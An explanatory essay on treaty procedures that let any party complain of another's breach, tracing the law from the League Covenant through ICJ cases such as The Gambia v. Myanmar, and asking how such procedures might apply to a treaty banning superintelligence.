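# Treaty complaint procedures open to every party: their record and their use for AI

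## What does it mean that any party to a treaty may complain about another?

Many treaties set up a standing court, committee or council (a "review body") to hear complaints that a state has broken the treaty. Some let any party complain, even one that the breach did not harm. A party is a state that has agreed to be bound by the treaty. Lawyers use "inter-state complaint", "inter-state communication" and "state-to-state complaint" interchangeably for a complaint by one state against another. *Inter-state complaints*, a guide by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), lists seven United Nations human rights treaties under which one state can complain to a committee about another. Several weapons and environmental treaties have a similar procedure.

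Under the usual, narrower rule in international law, a state may complain only of harm to itself. Suppose there are five states, Arden, Borea, Calder, Doria and Elmet, and a crowd storms Calder's embassy in Doria while the Dorian police look on. Doria owed Calder a duty to protect the building, so the claim belongs to Calder, which can ask for an apology or money. The other three states may protest without any special legal ground, but a protest isn't a legal claim.

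Now suppose that each of the five keeps frozen stocks of a cattle virus that could kill herds on any continent if it escaped. They sign a treaty to destroy the stocks and never grow the virus again. Two years later, Arden suspects that a laboratory in Doria is growing it. Arden is an ocean away from Doria and none of its cattle have died. If the virus did escape, Calder, which borders Doria, would probably suffer first. Arden would have no grounds for complaint under the embassy rule, but it can complain under the virus treaty because the five wrote in a right for any party to do so.

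They would do that partly because Doria made its promise to the other four together. Lawyers call this an obligation *erga omnes partes* (Latin for "towards all the parties"), which is a treaty duty that a state owes to all the other parties jointly, giving each of them a legal interest in its performance. Human rights treaties depend heavily on this idea, because a government can mistreat its own citizens without harming any other state, and if only harmed states could complain, there would often be no state entitled to do so.

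The virus treaty is also a bargain. Arden gave up its stock only because the others promised to give up theirs, and if Doria cheats, every party's position changes. A duty that each party keeps only because the others do is called an interdependent obligation, and disarmament treaties are the standard example. Calder, with a possible outbreak just over its border, may also be a specially affected state, one that a breach harms more directly than it harms the rest. Even without a treaty clause to help it, Arden may have standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow such claims where the duty protects a collective interest.

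### From complaint to consequence

Procedures differ a good deal between treaties, but most of the steps recur. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets out the steps in detail, with short deadlines, in its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) has a slower procedure that puts more emphasis on reaching a friendly settlement. Arden's case against Doria could follow either procedure.

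The **trigger** is the act that starts a review. Here Arden writes to the treaty's secretariat, its permanent staff, to say whom it accuses and of what. How much the letter must include depends on what Arden wants. To request an on-site inspection under the chemical weapons rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a state must name the country, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. It must also describe its concern about non-compliance and hand over the information behind it. Arden's information might be satellite pictures of new cold stores and a customs record of laboratory equipment.

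**Notice.** The secretariat then passes the complaint to Doria. The Director-General of the chemical weapons organisation has 24 hours to forward a request for clarification to the accused state.

**Clarification.** Doria can now explain itself, and it may have an innocent explanation, such as that the laboratory makes vaccine. The CWC gives the accused state ten days to answer. If Arden finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Executive Council, a body of member governments, may have a group of experts examine the available information. Arden can then demand a special session of the Council. If it still has doubts 60 days after its first request to the Council, it may ask for a special session of the conference of all parties. Under the United Nations convention on racial discrimination, the accused state has three months to reply in writing. If the two states have not settled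 the matter within six months after the accused state receives the complaint, either can bring it back to the committee.

**Admissibility.** The review body must decide whether it may take the complaint. The committee on racial discrimination first checks that the victims have tried the country's courts and other domestic remedies, unless those are unreasonably slow. Some environmental treaties bring back the ordinary rule at this stage. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* points out that a party complaining under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety must be "directly affected or likely to be directly affected". Calder could probably meet that test, but Arden would find it harder.

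The chemical weapons treaty has a different way of screening inspection requests. An inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes, within 12 hours of receiving the request, to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the Council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the Council instead had to approve each inspection by three quarters, a little over a quarter of its members could protect a friendly country by withholding their votes.

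**Fact-finding.** The strongest tool for finding out what is in the Dorian laboratory is a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Under the CWC, the inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It must give the team access within the site to establish the relevant facts, but it may shield sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty. Arden could send an observer if Doria agreed. If Doria refused, the refusal would go into the final report, along with the inspectors' assessment of how much access and cooperation they got.

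Under the racial discrimination convention, a committee gathers information and then hands the dispute to a conciliation commission of five people, normally chosen with the consent of both states. If the states cannot agree on all the members within three months, the committee fills the empty places from its own ranks by a two-thirds vote. The commission can ask the states concerned for further information, but it has no right under the procedure to enter a country to investigate.

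A **finding** of non-compliance is a review body's formal conclusion that a party has broken the treaty. If inspectors report live virus in a Dorian freezer, the body must still decide whether that amounts to a violation. Doria may well argue that the freezer was an uncatalogued leftover and that the treaty forbids only deliberate storage. In a chemical weapons case, the Executive Council draws the conclusion from the inspectors' report. It also considers whether the request fell within the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right, so Arden takes a risk by complaining. In a racial discrimination case, the commission reports on the facts and recommends a settlement, and the two states have three months to say whether they accept.

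A finding usually has modest consequences. The chemical weapons Council can take measures to put things right and can recommend further action to the conference of all parties. If it decides that the complaint was an abuse, it considers whether the accuser should bear part of the cost of the inspection. The racial discrimination procedure ends when the committee's chairman sends the report and the two states' replies to the other parties. According to *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, a state that breaches an environmental treaty may get advice or be asked for special reports or a plan of action. The harsher measures are a declaration of non-compliance and the suspension of some of its rights under the treaty. Doria might accept the finding and burn its stock in front of witnesses. If it refuses, the procedure can do little more, and the other four have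 to decide for themselves how to respond.

### Who decides, and who can start a case

The five states could have made a court the review body. Judges would then hear Arden and Doria on equal terms and give a final judgment that binds both. However, *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* reports that international courts are often criticized for how they handle scientific evidence, and a dispute over what a laboratory was growing would depend on such evidence.

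An expert committee can include people who know the subject. The one on racial discrimination has 18 members, whom the parties elect by secret ballot for four years and who serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Environmental committees often mix lawyers with scientists. But expert committees have weaker legal force, because they mostly make recommendations and the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all the states in the treaty, makes the final decision. It usually endorses what the committee proposes, but it can depart from the proposal or adopt only part of it.

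The parties can also decide complaints themselves through a council of governments, like the Executive Council for chemical weapons. One advantage is that the states that reach the finding are the ones that would have to act on it. But if Elmet sells Doria half its grain, Elmet's vote may depend more on that trade than on the evidence about cattle viruses. A member who is also a civil servant may also have a duty to report back home, and an accused state that knows this will be careful about what it shares. In practice, a committee can resemble a council. For example, the committee under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, consists of state representatives.

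A complaint by another party is one of four common ways a case can start, and few treaties allow all four. A state can report itself. Doria might discover the freezer on its own and ask for help destroying the contents safely, which is easier than answering an accusation. The review body or the secretariat can open a case, for instance when Doria's annual report does not arrive. Some treaties also let private persons or campaign groups complain, although states tend to restrict this. Under the United Nations convention on racial discrimination, any party may complain about any other without further permission, but individuals who say they are victims can complain only about a state that has made a separate declaration accepting such complaints.

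*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* gives two reasons for letting parties complain about each other even when cases can start in other ways: it makes the states themselves answerable for seeing that everyone carries out the treaty, and it brings more actors into the process. The virus case suggests a more practical reason. A secretariat that relies on the parties' own reports will see only what Doria chooses to declare, but Arden has satellites that might show what Doria leaves out.

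### The "friendly right"

The general form of this right dates from the end of the First World War, when the victors founded the League of Nations to keep the peace. The U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* reprints the League's founding treaty with notes. Article 11 made any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League", whether or not it immediately affected a member, and any member could then have the Secretary-General call a meeting of the League's Council. Its second paragraph also gave each member the "friendly right" to bring to the Assembly or the Council any circumstance that threatened to disturb peace, or the good understanding on which peace depends.

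The word "friendly" answered an old objection. Wilson (1919) said in *Address at the Stadium in Balboa Park in San Diego, California* that international law had until then "made it an unfriendly act" for a nation to raise a matter that did not immediately affect its own fortunes and rights. President Woodrow Wilson was touring the United States to win support for the treaty, and may have drawn the contrast more sharply than a lawyer would. But the speech shows how much he expected of the article, which he took more pride in than any other part of the Covenant.

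Any member could raise a matter under Article 11 of the Covenant, but a member accused this way could block action. Article 5 generally required the agreement of every member at the meeting, and Article 4 let a member without a Council seat sit on the Council whenever it discussed something that specially affected that member's interests. Article 15, on disputes between members, avoided this problem by excluding the disputing states when determining whether a report was unanimous.

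Article 35 of the United Nations Charter carried the right over in 1945. Any UN member may bring to the Security Council or the General Assembly any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute, even if the member is not involved. The article's next paragraph limits states outside the UN to disputes to which they are parties, and requires them first to accept the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. The Security Council may then investigate under Article 34, but does not have to.

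Both articles concern danger to peace, and a state can use them without alleging that anyone has broken a rule. The complaint procedures in later treaties cover only breaches of one agreement, and they add details that the League Covenant and the Charter left open, such as deadlines for a reply and a set way of establishing the facts.

People who propose treaties on advanced AI now ask whether such a procedure could work there. They assume that a dangerous AI system built in one country could harm people in every country. Many have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they fear its makers could not control. On that assumption, every government has a stake in what the others build. A government that learned of a forbidden project abroad would be in Arden's position. It would not yet have been harmed, and if it had to wait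 for harm before complaining, the complaint might come too late.

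## Does international law let a state complain of a breach that did not harm it in particular?

A treaty can give every party an express right to complain, as the chemical weapons and racial discrimination conventions do. Without such a clause, a state has to rely on general international law. In 1966 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, rejected claims by two states that had suffered no harm of their own, but since 2012 it has let such states sue over treaties that protect an interest common to all the parties.

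### From refusal to a "legal interest" for all

After the First World War, the League of Nations put the former German colony of South West Africa, now Namibia, under South African administration. The terms, called a mandate, required South Africa to promote the inhabitants' welfare. South Africa extended apartheid to them instead, and in 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, two former League members, sued. South Africa's conduct had not harmed either country, but they relied on a clause in the mandate that let League members take "any dispute whatever" about its terms to the international court.

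The ICJ decided in 1962, by eight votes to seven, that this clause gave it the power to hear the case. In 1966 it dismissed the case anyway. The judges split seven to seven, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, broke the tie. The majority reasoned that a League member could sue over South Africa's promise to let members' missionaries work in the territory, because South Africa had made that promise to the members themselves. But it held that South Africa owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the League as an organisation, so a single member could raise them in the League's Council and had no legal right of its own to enforce in court. Ethiopia and Liberia were in effect asking for an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that any member of a community may bring in the public interest. Some national legal systems allow this, but the majority held that international law did not.

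That left nobody able to enforce the duty in court. The League had dissolved in 1946, and the people of the territory could not sue, because only states can appear before the ICJ in a dispute.

The Court began to retreat four years later, in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. Belgium lost because the claim belonged to Canada. But in paragraphs 33 and 34, the judges distinguished the duties a state owes to another particular state from those it owes to the international community as a whole. As examples of duties to the whole community, they gave the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. They said these rights were so important that all states had a legal interest in protecting them.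 They called such duties obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). Obligations *erga omnes partes* are those owed to all the parties to a treaty.

Many lawyers read the passage as an apology for the 1966 judgment. If so, it was a cautious one, because the judges did not need the distinction to decide the case, and they added in paragraph 91 that human rights treaties of worldwide scope did not let states protect victims regardless of nationality. The Court later mentioned obligations *erga omnes* in other cases but, according to *Identification of Erga Omnes Standing* (Chen, 2026), did not connect them to standing until 2012.

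### The two articles on state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the distinction into its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as existing law.

Article 42 defines when a state is "injured". If Doria fails to protect Calder's embassy, Calder is injured because Doria owed that duty to Calder individually. If Doria breaks the cattle virus treaty and the virus spreads to Calder, Calder is also injured, because the breach of a shared duty specially affects it. Under Article 42(b)(ii), Arden, Borea and Elmet may also count as injured, even if none of their cattle fall sick, if Doria's breach radically changes the position of all the other parties with respect to keeping the duty themselves.

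Under Article 48, a state that is not injured in any of these ways may still hold the wrongdoer responsible in two cases. The first is when the duty is owed to a group of states that includes the complaining state, and the duty protects a collective interest of that group. The second is when the duty is owed to the international community as a whole.

Under Article 48, a state that was not injured can demand that the breach end and not recur, and it can demand reparation for the injured state or for the people whom the duty protects. An injured state can also claim reparation for itself and take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a trade agreement, meant to make the wrongdoer stop. Article 54 leaves open whether a state that was not injured may take countermeasures too. Claus Kress, the judge ad hoc whom Myanmar had appointed in the case described below,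 noted that the Court did not have that question before it (Kress, 2022, *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*).

### Belgium, Senegal and The Gambia

Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, lived in Senegal after his fall from power in 1990. Victims accused him of mass torture, and some filed complaints in Belgium. Under the Convention against Torture, a party that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite him or hand the case to its prosecutors. Senegal did neither, and Belgium sued in 2009. Belgium argued that any party could bring the case, and that it also had a special interest because some complainants were Belgian nationals.

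In its 2012 judgment, the Court accepted the first argument and said it did not need to consider the second. All parties to the convention had a common interest in preventing torture and in seeing torturers punished, so each party owed these duties to all the others. The Court found that Senegal had broken them. Senegal then agreed with the African Union to set up a special tribunal, which convicted Habré in 2016.

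In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) allowed a complete outsider to bring a case. Belgium had some connection to the victims in its earlier case, but The Gambia is a small West African state thousands of miles from Myanmar. On 11 November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes between parties about the convention to the ICJ. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had no standing, and the Court rejected the objection.

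They started from a 1951 advisory opinion, in which the Court had said that parties to the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it, only a common interest in its purposes. From this they concluded that any party may hold another responsible for a breach, including in court, without showing a special interest. They also reasoned that if the law required a special interest, in many situations no state could make a claim.

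Myanmar argued that a right to hold a state responsible was different from a right to sue it. The International Court of Justice replied that this distinction had "no basis in law". Myanmar also invoked the rule that a state may bring claims only for its own nationals. The judges answered that this rule belongs to diplomatic protection, in which a state brings a claim over an injury to its citizen, whereas The Gambia was asserting the interest of all the parties. They added that the victims of genocide are often nationals of the state that commits it.

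The vote on standing was 15 to 1. Judge Xue Hanqin of China dissented, as she had in the Belgian case, where she had written that each party's interest in compliance does not by itself give it standing to sue.

In its non-binding advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the Court extended this reasoning beyond human rights to a physical danger that crosses borders. It held unanimously that every state owes all others a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate system from greenhouse gases. It also treated duties under the climate treaties as obligations *erga omnes partes*, owed to every party to the treaty. A state that climate change has not specially harmed may therefore hold another responsible for a breach, although it cannot claim compensation for itself.

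### The judgment of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled on the genocide claim itself, finding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide during the army's 2017 "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reported that this was the first time in the Court's 80 years that it had held a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it had found only that Serbia failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to help punish it.

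About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine before the Myanmar army's operations in 2017, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). On 25 August, an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began its operations the same day. The ICJ judges did not fix a total number of deaths but considered an estimate of at least 10,000 well supported. They also found that more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh.

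The Genocide Convention lists acts that amount to genocide if someone commits them with intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. The Court found three of them: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. It did not find the fourth act that The Gambia alleged, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide drawn from the judgment and the joint dissent, gives the votes on the other claims:

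| Claim | Outcome | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks | Upheld | 9–6 |
| Failure to punish those responsible | Upheld | 11–4 |
| Failure to pass the laws the convention requires | Upheld | 14–1 |
| Direct and public incitement of private persons | Rejected | 14–1 |

The Court also found that Myanmar had broken an order of January 2020 to preserve evidence.

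Intent was the hardest question. The majority kept two strict tests from earlier cases. The evidence of genocide must be "fully conclusive", and where a court infers intent from conduct, that intent must be the only reasonable inference. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the judges weighed the killings together with hate speech, earlier military operations, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the destruction and resettlement of Rohingya villages. They also allowed themselves to draw inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the relevant information or had kept investigators out. They said an intent to destroy the group could exist alongside a military aim, so showing that the army was fighting insurgents did not by itself defeat the claim.

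The six dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations, so genocide was not the only one. As Akin reports, they also thought the majority had diluted the standard of proof by accumulating contextual material. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, attributes the disagreement to what the evidence permitted, since both sides accepted the same test. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the majority's approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this won't necessarily strengthen the convention.

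A state that suffered no harm is at some disadvantage in gathering evidence. The Gambia had no refugees to interview at home and no troops or diplomats in the burned villages. It used factual reports by UN investigators, which the Court regarded as generally reliable, and its case might well have failed without them.

The Court ordered Myanmar to stop any continuing breaches, to investigate suspects and prosecute them where warranted, and to guarantee that the violations would not recur. Myanmar must let the Rohingya return safely, restore or replace their property, and pay compensation where restitution isn't enough. It has two years to report what it has restored and what compensation it proposes, and the Court will decide the compensation in a later phase.

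These orders answered a question about standing that the judges had left open in 2022. They had said then that any party may sue to establish a breach and bring it to an end, but they did not address money or property for the victims. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice held that The Gambia could seek reparation in the interest of the Rohingya. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, that this was the first time the Court had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission had conceded in 2001 that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond existing law, and Myanmar had stressed how little state practice there was to support it. The Court still declined to order citizenship for all Rohingya,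 which The Gambia had also requested.

The case took seven years and eight days from filing to judgment. The Court issued its first protective order within eleven weeks, but Myanmar's preliminary objections, including the one on standing, suspended the main case for 18 months. The Court did not hold hearings on genocide until January 2026. South Africa's genocide case against Israel, filed in December 2023, may take longer. Israel's last written pleading is due in May 2029, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

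Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" the next day, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). A week after the judgment, state media reported that President Min Aung Hlaing, who had commanded the army in 2017, had told his cabinet that Myanmar would not comply with measures it considered inappropriate. He did not specify which measures, but the Associated Press, in *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026), understood him to be resisting reparations, safe returns and prosecutions.

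The judgment is final and binds Myanmar, but the Court cannot enforce it. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, The Gambia can take non-compliance to the Security Council. China and Russia, which are close to Myanmar's government, could block action there, as HeadTopics' *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply* noted. Other governments can still act on the finding. Within days of the judgment, Britain sanctioned five senior officers and announced plans to restrict aviation fuel supplies to Myanmar.

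### Two ways to wrong every party

In the genocide and torture cases, the breach offended all the parties but did not weaken their own reasons to comply. If one state tortures prisoners, its neighbours have just as much reason as before not to torture theirs. Article 48 is mainly meant for duties of this kind.

Disarmament duties are interdependent, so one state's breach changes what the other parties have reason to do. If Doria secretly rebuilds its virus stock, Arden may decide that it needs one too. Article 42(b)(ii) covers this situation. The International Law Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties and nuclear-free zones as examples.

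The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules on treaties, has a matching provision. Article 60(2)(c) lets any other party suspend the treaty for itself if one party's serious ("material") breach radically changes every party's position with respect to performing the treaty. The suspending party need not show special harm or get the others to agree. It must normally notify them and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. For treaties of a humanitarian character, Article 60(5) rules out suspending the provisions that protect people, so a state may not suspend a ban on torture because another state has broken it.

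The same treaty can fit both descriptions. The Commission's commentary on Article 48 also mentions a regional nuclear-free zone, this time as an example of a collective interest. A secret bomb in such a zone endangers everyone in the region and gives the neighbours a reason to build their own.

### Which description fits a ban on dangerous AI?

No court has considered this, so this analysis is based on the wording of the articles. Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to build superintelligence and requires them to report any very large AI training run.

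Article 48 easily fits an AI treaty, because its parties would be protecting their populations from a danger that crosses borders, which is a collective interest on any ordinary reading. Every party could then complain of any breach, including a small one such as a missing report, without proving that the forbidden system would have harmed it.

Whether Article 42(b)(ii) also fits depends on why governments fear superintelligence. If a government believes that the makers of a superintelligence could control it and would gain a decisive military or economic advantage, it will hold back only while its rivals do, so a rival's secret project radically changes its position. If a government believes that nobody could control such a system, a rival's project puts it in great danger but gives it little reason to start its own, since a second uncontrollable system would only add to the danger. On that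 view, the ban is closer to the ban on genocide than to a disarmament treaty.

Governments will probably hold some mixture of these beliefs, and I expect fear of a rival's advantage to strongly influence the few states able to build such systems. However, Article 42(b)(ii) refers to *all* the other parties, and a state with no advanced chips gives up nothing by continuing to comply. But many parties to nuclear treaties could not have built a bomb either, and the Commission still used disarmament as its standard example. The core ban would therefore probably count as interdependent, while the reporting duties mostly would not, unless a state broke them to hide a forbidden project.

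The classification matters most after a breach. If the ban is interdependent, every party may be able to suspend it lawfully once one party seriously breaches it. This makes some sense for arms control, because it lets states restore a balance. For a technology that its makers might not be able to control, it could be the worst response, because one secret project would free every other party to start its own. Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rules for breaches, so the drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this, for example by forbidding suspension until a review body had found non-compliance. They would have to weigh that against the risk that a state that feels exposed and cannot lawfully suspend the treaty will withdraw.

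A state that complained without an AI treaty could use the climate opinion at most as a starting point for arguing that the duty to prevent serious harm across borders also covers dangerous AI. The Court was dealing with greenhouse gases and with decades of scientific reports that governments had approved. Governments have no comparable agreement on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### The case against wide standing

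The way states write treaties gives some support to Judge Xue's distinction between having an interest and having a right to sue. Under Article 21 of the Convention against Torture, one state can complain about another to the treaty's expert committee only if both have made a declaration accepting the procedure. It seems odd for states to make a complaint to a committee optional if any party could already take the same matter to a court. The best reply is that states could also opt out of the separate ICJ clauses in the torture and genocide conventions when they joined. Myanmar entered a reservation, a statement excluding part of a treaty, to Article VIII of the Genocide Convention, which concerns appeals to other UN bodies, but not to Article IX, the ICJ clause.

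Myanmar also objected that Bangladesh was "the most natural State" to bring the case, since it borders Myanmar and took in the refugees. Myanmar argued that The Gambia's standing should therefore depend on Bangladesh's, and Bangladesh could not sue because it had made a reservation to Article IX. The International Court of Justice held that Bangladesh's plight did not affect the other parties' right to assert the common interest. I find this persuasive as law, since otherwise one neighbour's reservation, or its fear of a stronger state, could stop every party from suing a wrongdoer. But a distant state's lawsuit could still interfere with diplomacy. Bangladesh might have preferred to negotiate the refugees' return, and in an AI dispute the problem would be serious if two major powers were quietly negotiating while a third state insisted on a public case.

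Critics also fear a flood of politically motivated cases. Myanmar warned of a "proliferation of disputes" and said that The Gambia was a front for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states that had backed the case. The Court unanimously rejected the claim that The Gambia was a front, because it had sued in its own name and outside support did not change this. Cases brought by states that were not harmed in particular have increased but are still few. Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in 2023, South Africa sued Israel later that year, and Nicaragua sued Germany in 2024 over its support for Israel. Litigation is expensive, and most governments have strong reasons to avoid accusing one another.

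The objection that worries me most for AI is that a government negotiating a new treaty may refuse to give a court jurisdiction over it, or may not join, if it expects that any party could sue it. The judges in 2022 were interpreting a convention from 1948, whose parties had already accepted Article IX. Negotiators of a new treaty can take the judgment into account before they accept a similar clause.

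### Standing does not give a court jurisdiction

A state with standing also needs a court with jurisdiction over the accused state, and the ICJ has jurisdiction only if that state consents. A state can consent to a single case, join a treaty with a clause like Article IX, or file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, usually with exceptions. In *South West Africa*, Ethiopia and Liberia had a court with jurisdiction but lost for lack of a legal interest. More often, states have had standing but no court with jurisdiction.

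In 1991 Portugal sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia then occupied. In 1995 the Court agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination is an obligation *erga omnes*, but it declined to decide the case because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. In 2006 the Court also dismissed the Democratic Republic of the Congo's genocide case against Rwanda for lack of consent. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation to Article IX, and the Court held that it still needed Rwanda's consent, however grave the accusation.

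The closest precedent for AI is probably the cases the Marshall Islands brought in 2014 against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States, Russia and China, did not consent, so those cases never began. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three, the British one on the President's casting vote. It held that the Marshall Islands had not made its accusation clear enough to these states beforehand for a legal "dispute" to exist. The Gambia, by contrast, sent Myanmar a diplomatic note setting out its legal position a month before suing, and the Court treated Myanmar's silence as evidence of disagreement.

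An advisory opinion does not require states' consent. The UN General Assembly requested one on climate change, and it could also ask the Court what duties states have regarding dangerous AI. The answer would carry legal weight, but it would not be a ruling that a particular state had broken the law.

A treaty can deal with standing and jurisdiction together by naming a review body and letting any party bring a complaint to it against any other. Joining the treaty then counts as consent to the body's jurisdiction, if the treaty allows no reservations to the clause. The body has no jurisdiction over states that do not join.

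## How have such complaints fared under human rights and labour treaties?

Human rights and labour treaties have the longest record of complaints between states. Governments have complained rarely, and mostly about states with which they were already in conflict. A few have complained solely on behalf of people in another country, most famously the four that complained about Greece's military rulers in 1967. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has relied less on governments to bring complaints because trade unionists and employers can also start one.

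### The UN committees

The international lawyer Balcerzak points out that of the seven UN human rights committees that can receive complaints from states, only the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) can do so without a separate declaration. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights such as free speech and a fair trial, requires declarations from both states, as does the torture convention. The Covenant also requires both states to agree again before a conciliation commission can take up the case.

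The racial discrimination convention has an automatic complaint procedure partly because of an accident of drafting. In 1954 a UN commission produced a draft of the covenant that let any party complain about any other and, as a last resort, go to the ICJ. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an ‘Amicable Solution’ in the Universal Human Rights System* (2021), the convention's drafters used that text as their model. A General Assembly committee later made the covenant's procedure optional and removed recourse to the ICJ, but it did not make the same changes to the convention.

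Politics may also have played a part. The lawyer Thomas Buergenthal, cited in Reilly and Trout's *Inter-state Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, attributed the difference to the Cold War. A procedure limited to racial discrimination looked like a propaganda tool that the Soviet Union and its allies could use against the West. France thought the strict system was justified for racial discrimination on moral and legal grounds, but too stringent for the covenant.

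Governments have worried much more about the ICJ than about the convention's committee, CERD. By 2021 they had entered 25 reservations to Article 22 of the convention, which lets one party take another to the ICJ, and none to the committee procedure. CERD can only make recommendations, and nobody used its procedure for the first 49 years after the convention took effect in January 1969. It then received three complaints within seven weeks.

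Qatar lodged two such complaints on 8 March 2018, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both had cut ties with Qatar the previous June, closed their borders to it and told Qataris to leave. The two states replied that the convention does not forbid treating people differently because of their nationality. CERD disagreed and declared both complaints admissible in August 2019, the first time any UN human rights committee had ruled on a complaint between states. Qatar had also sued the UAE at the ICJ, which accepted the UAE's reading of the convention in February 2021 and dismissed the case.

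By then the Gulf states had settled their dispute in an agreement signed at Al-Ula in Saudi Arabia on 5 January 2021. Qatar asked to suspend its complaints, and the two conciliation commissions agreed. They gave the states a year from the agreement to ask for the proceedings to restart, and neither commission is known to have resumed work. Diplomacy ended the blockade, and there is no sign that the complaints led to the agreement, although they did give Qatar something to drop in return.

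### Palestine v. Israel

On 23 April 2018 Palestine complained to the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination that Israel was practising racial discrimination, including segregation and apartheid, in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza. Israel has a reservation to Article 22 of the convention, so Palestine could not take the dispute to the ICJ under the convention and could complain only to the committee.

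Israel's main defence was that it had no treaty relations with Palestine. When Palestine joined the convention in 2014, Israel had told the UN Secretary-General that it did not regard Palestine as a state. CERD asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs for advice, and in July 2019 the office sided with Israel. It considered both Israel and Palestine to be parties to the convention, but thought that Israel's statement had prevented Palestine from acquiring any right to complain about Israel. Israel learned of this advice before CERD had decided how to use it, and sent CERD a note about it. CERD took Israel to be claiming that the advice was binding, and called the note undue pressure on its members, which Israel denied intending.

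On 12 December 2019 CERD decided, by ten votes to three with two abstentions, that it could hear Palestine's complaint against Israel. In CERD's *Inter-State communication submitted by the State of Palestine against Israel* (2021), the majority accepted that a state can normally exclude treaty relations with an entity it does not recognise. But it reasoned that the parties owe the ban on racial discrimination to one another collectively, so one party cannot, by its own declaration, stop another from using the enforcement procedure. Five members signed a dissent that would have let a party block complaints from any government it refused to recognise.

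Israel and Palestine next disputed whether Palestinians should have gone to the Israeli courts first. Israel argued that those courts were open to them. Palestine answered that this is not required when the alleged violations are official practice, as Opinio Juris' *A Procedural Win in Palestine’s Quest to Seek Justice* (2021) recounts. CERD agreed with Palestine and admitted the complaint on 30 April 2021. The UN's information service in Geneva reported that the committee did so by consensus, with four members not taking part (UN Geneva, 2021).

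The two states could not agree on who should sit on the conciliation commission, so CERD elected five of its own members. Between January 2022 and December 2023 the commission met nine times, invited both governments to Geneva, asked to visit Israel and looked for intermediaries. Israel attended none of the meetings, though its diplomats regularly asked the UN secretariat for updates. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza ended the commission's hope of bringing the two sides together.

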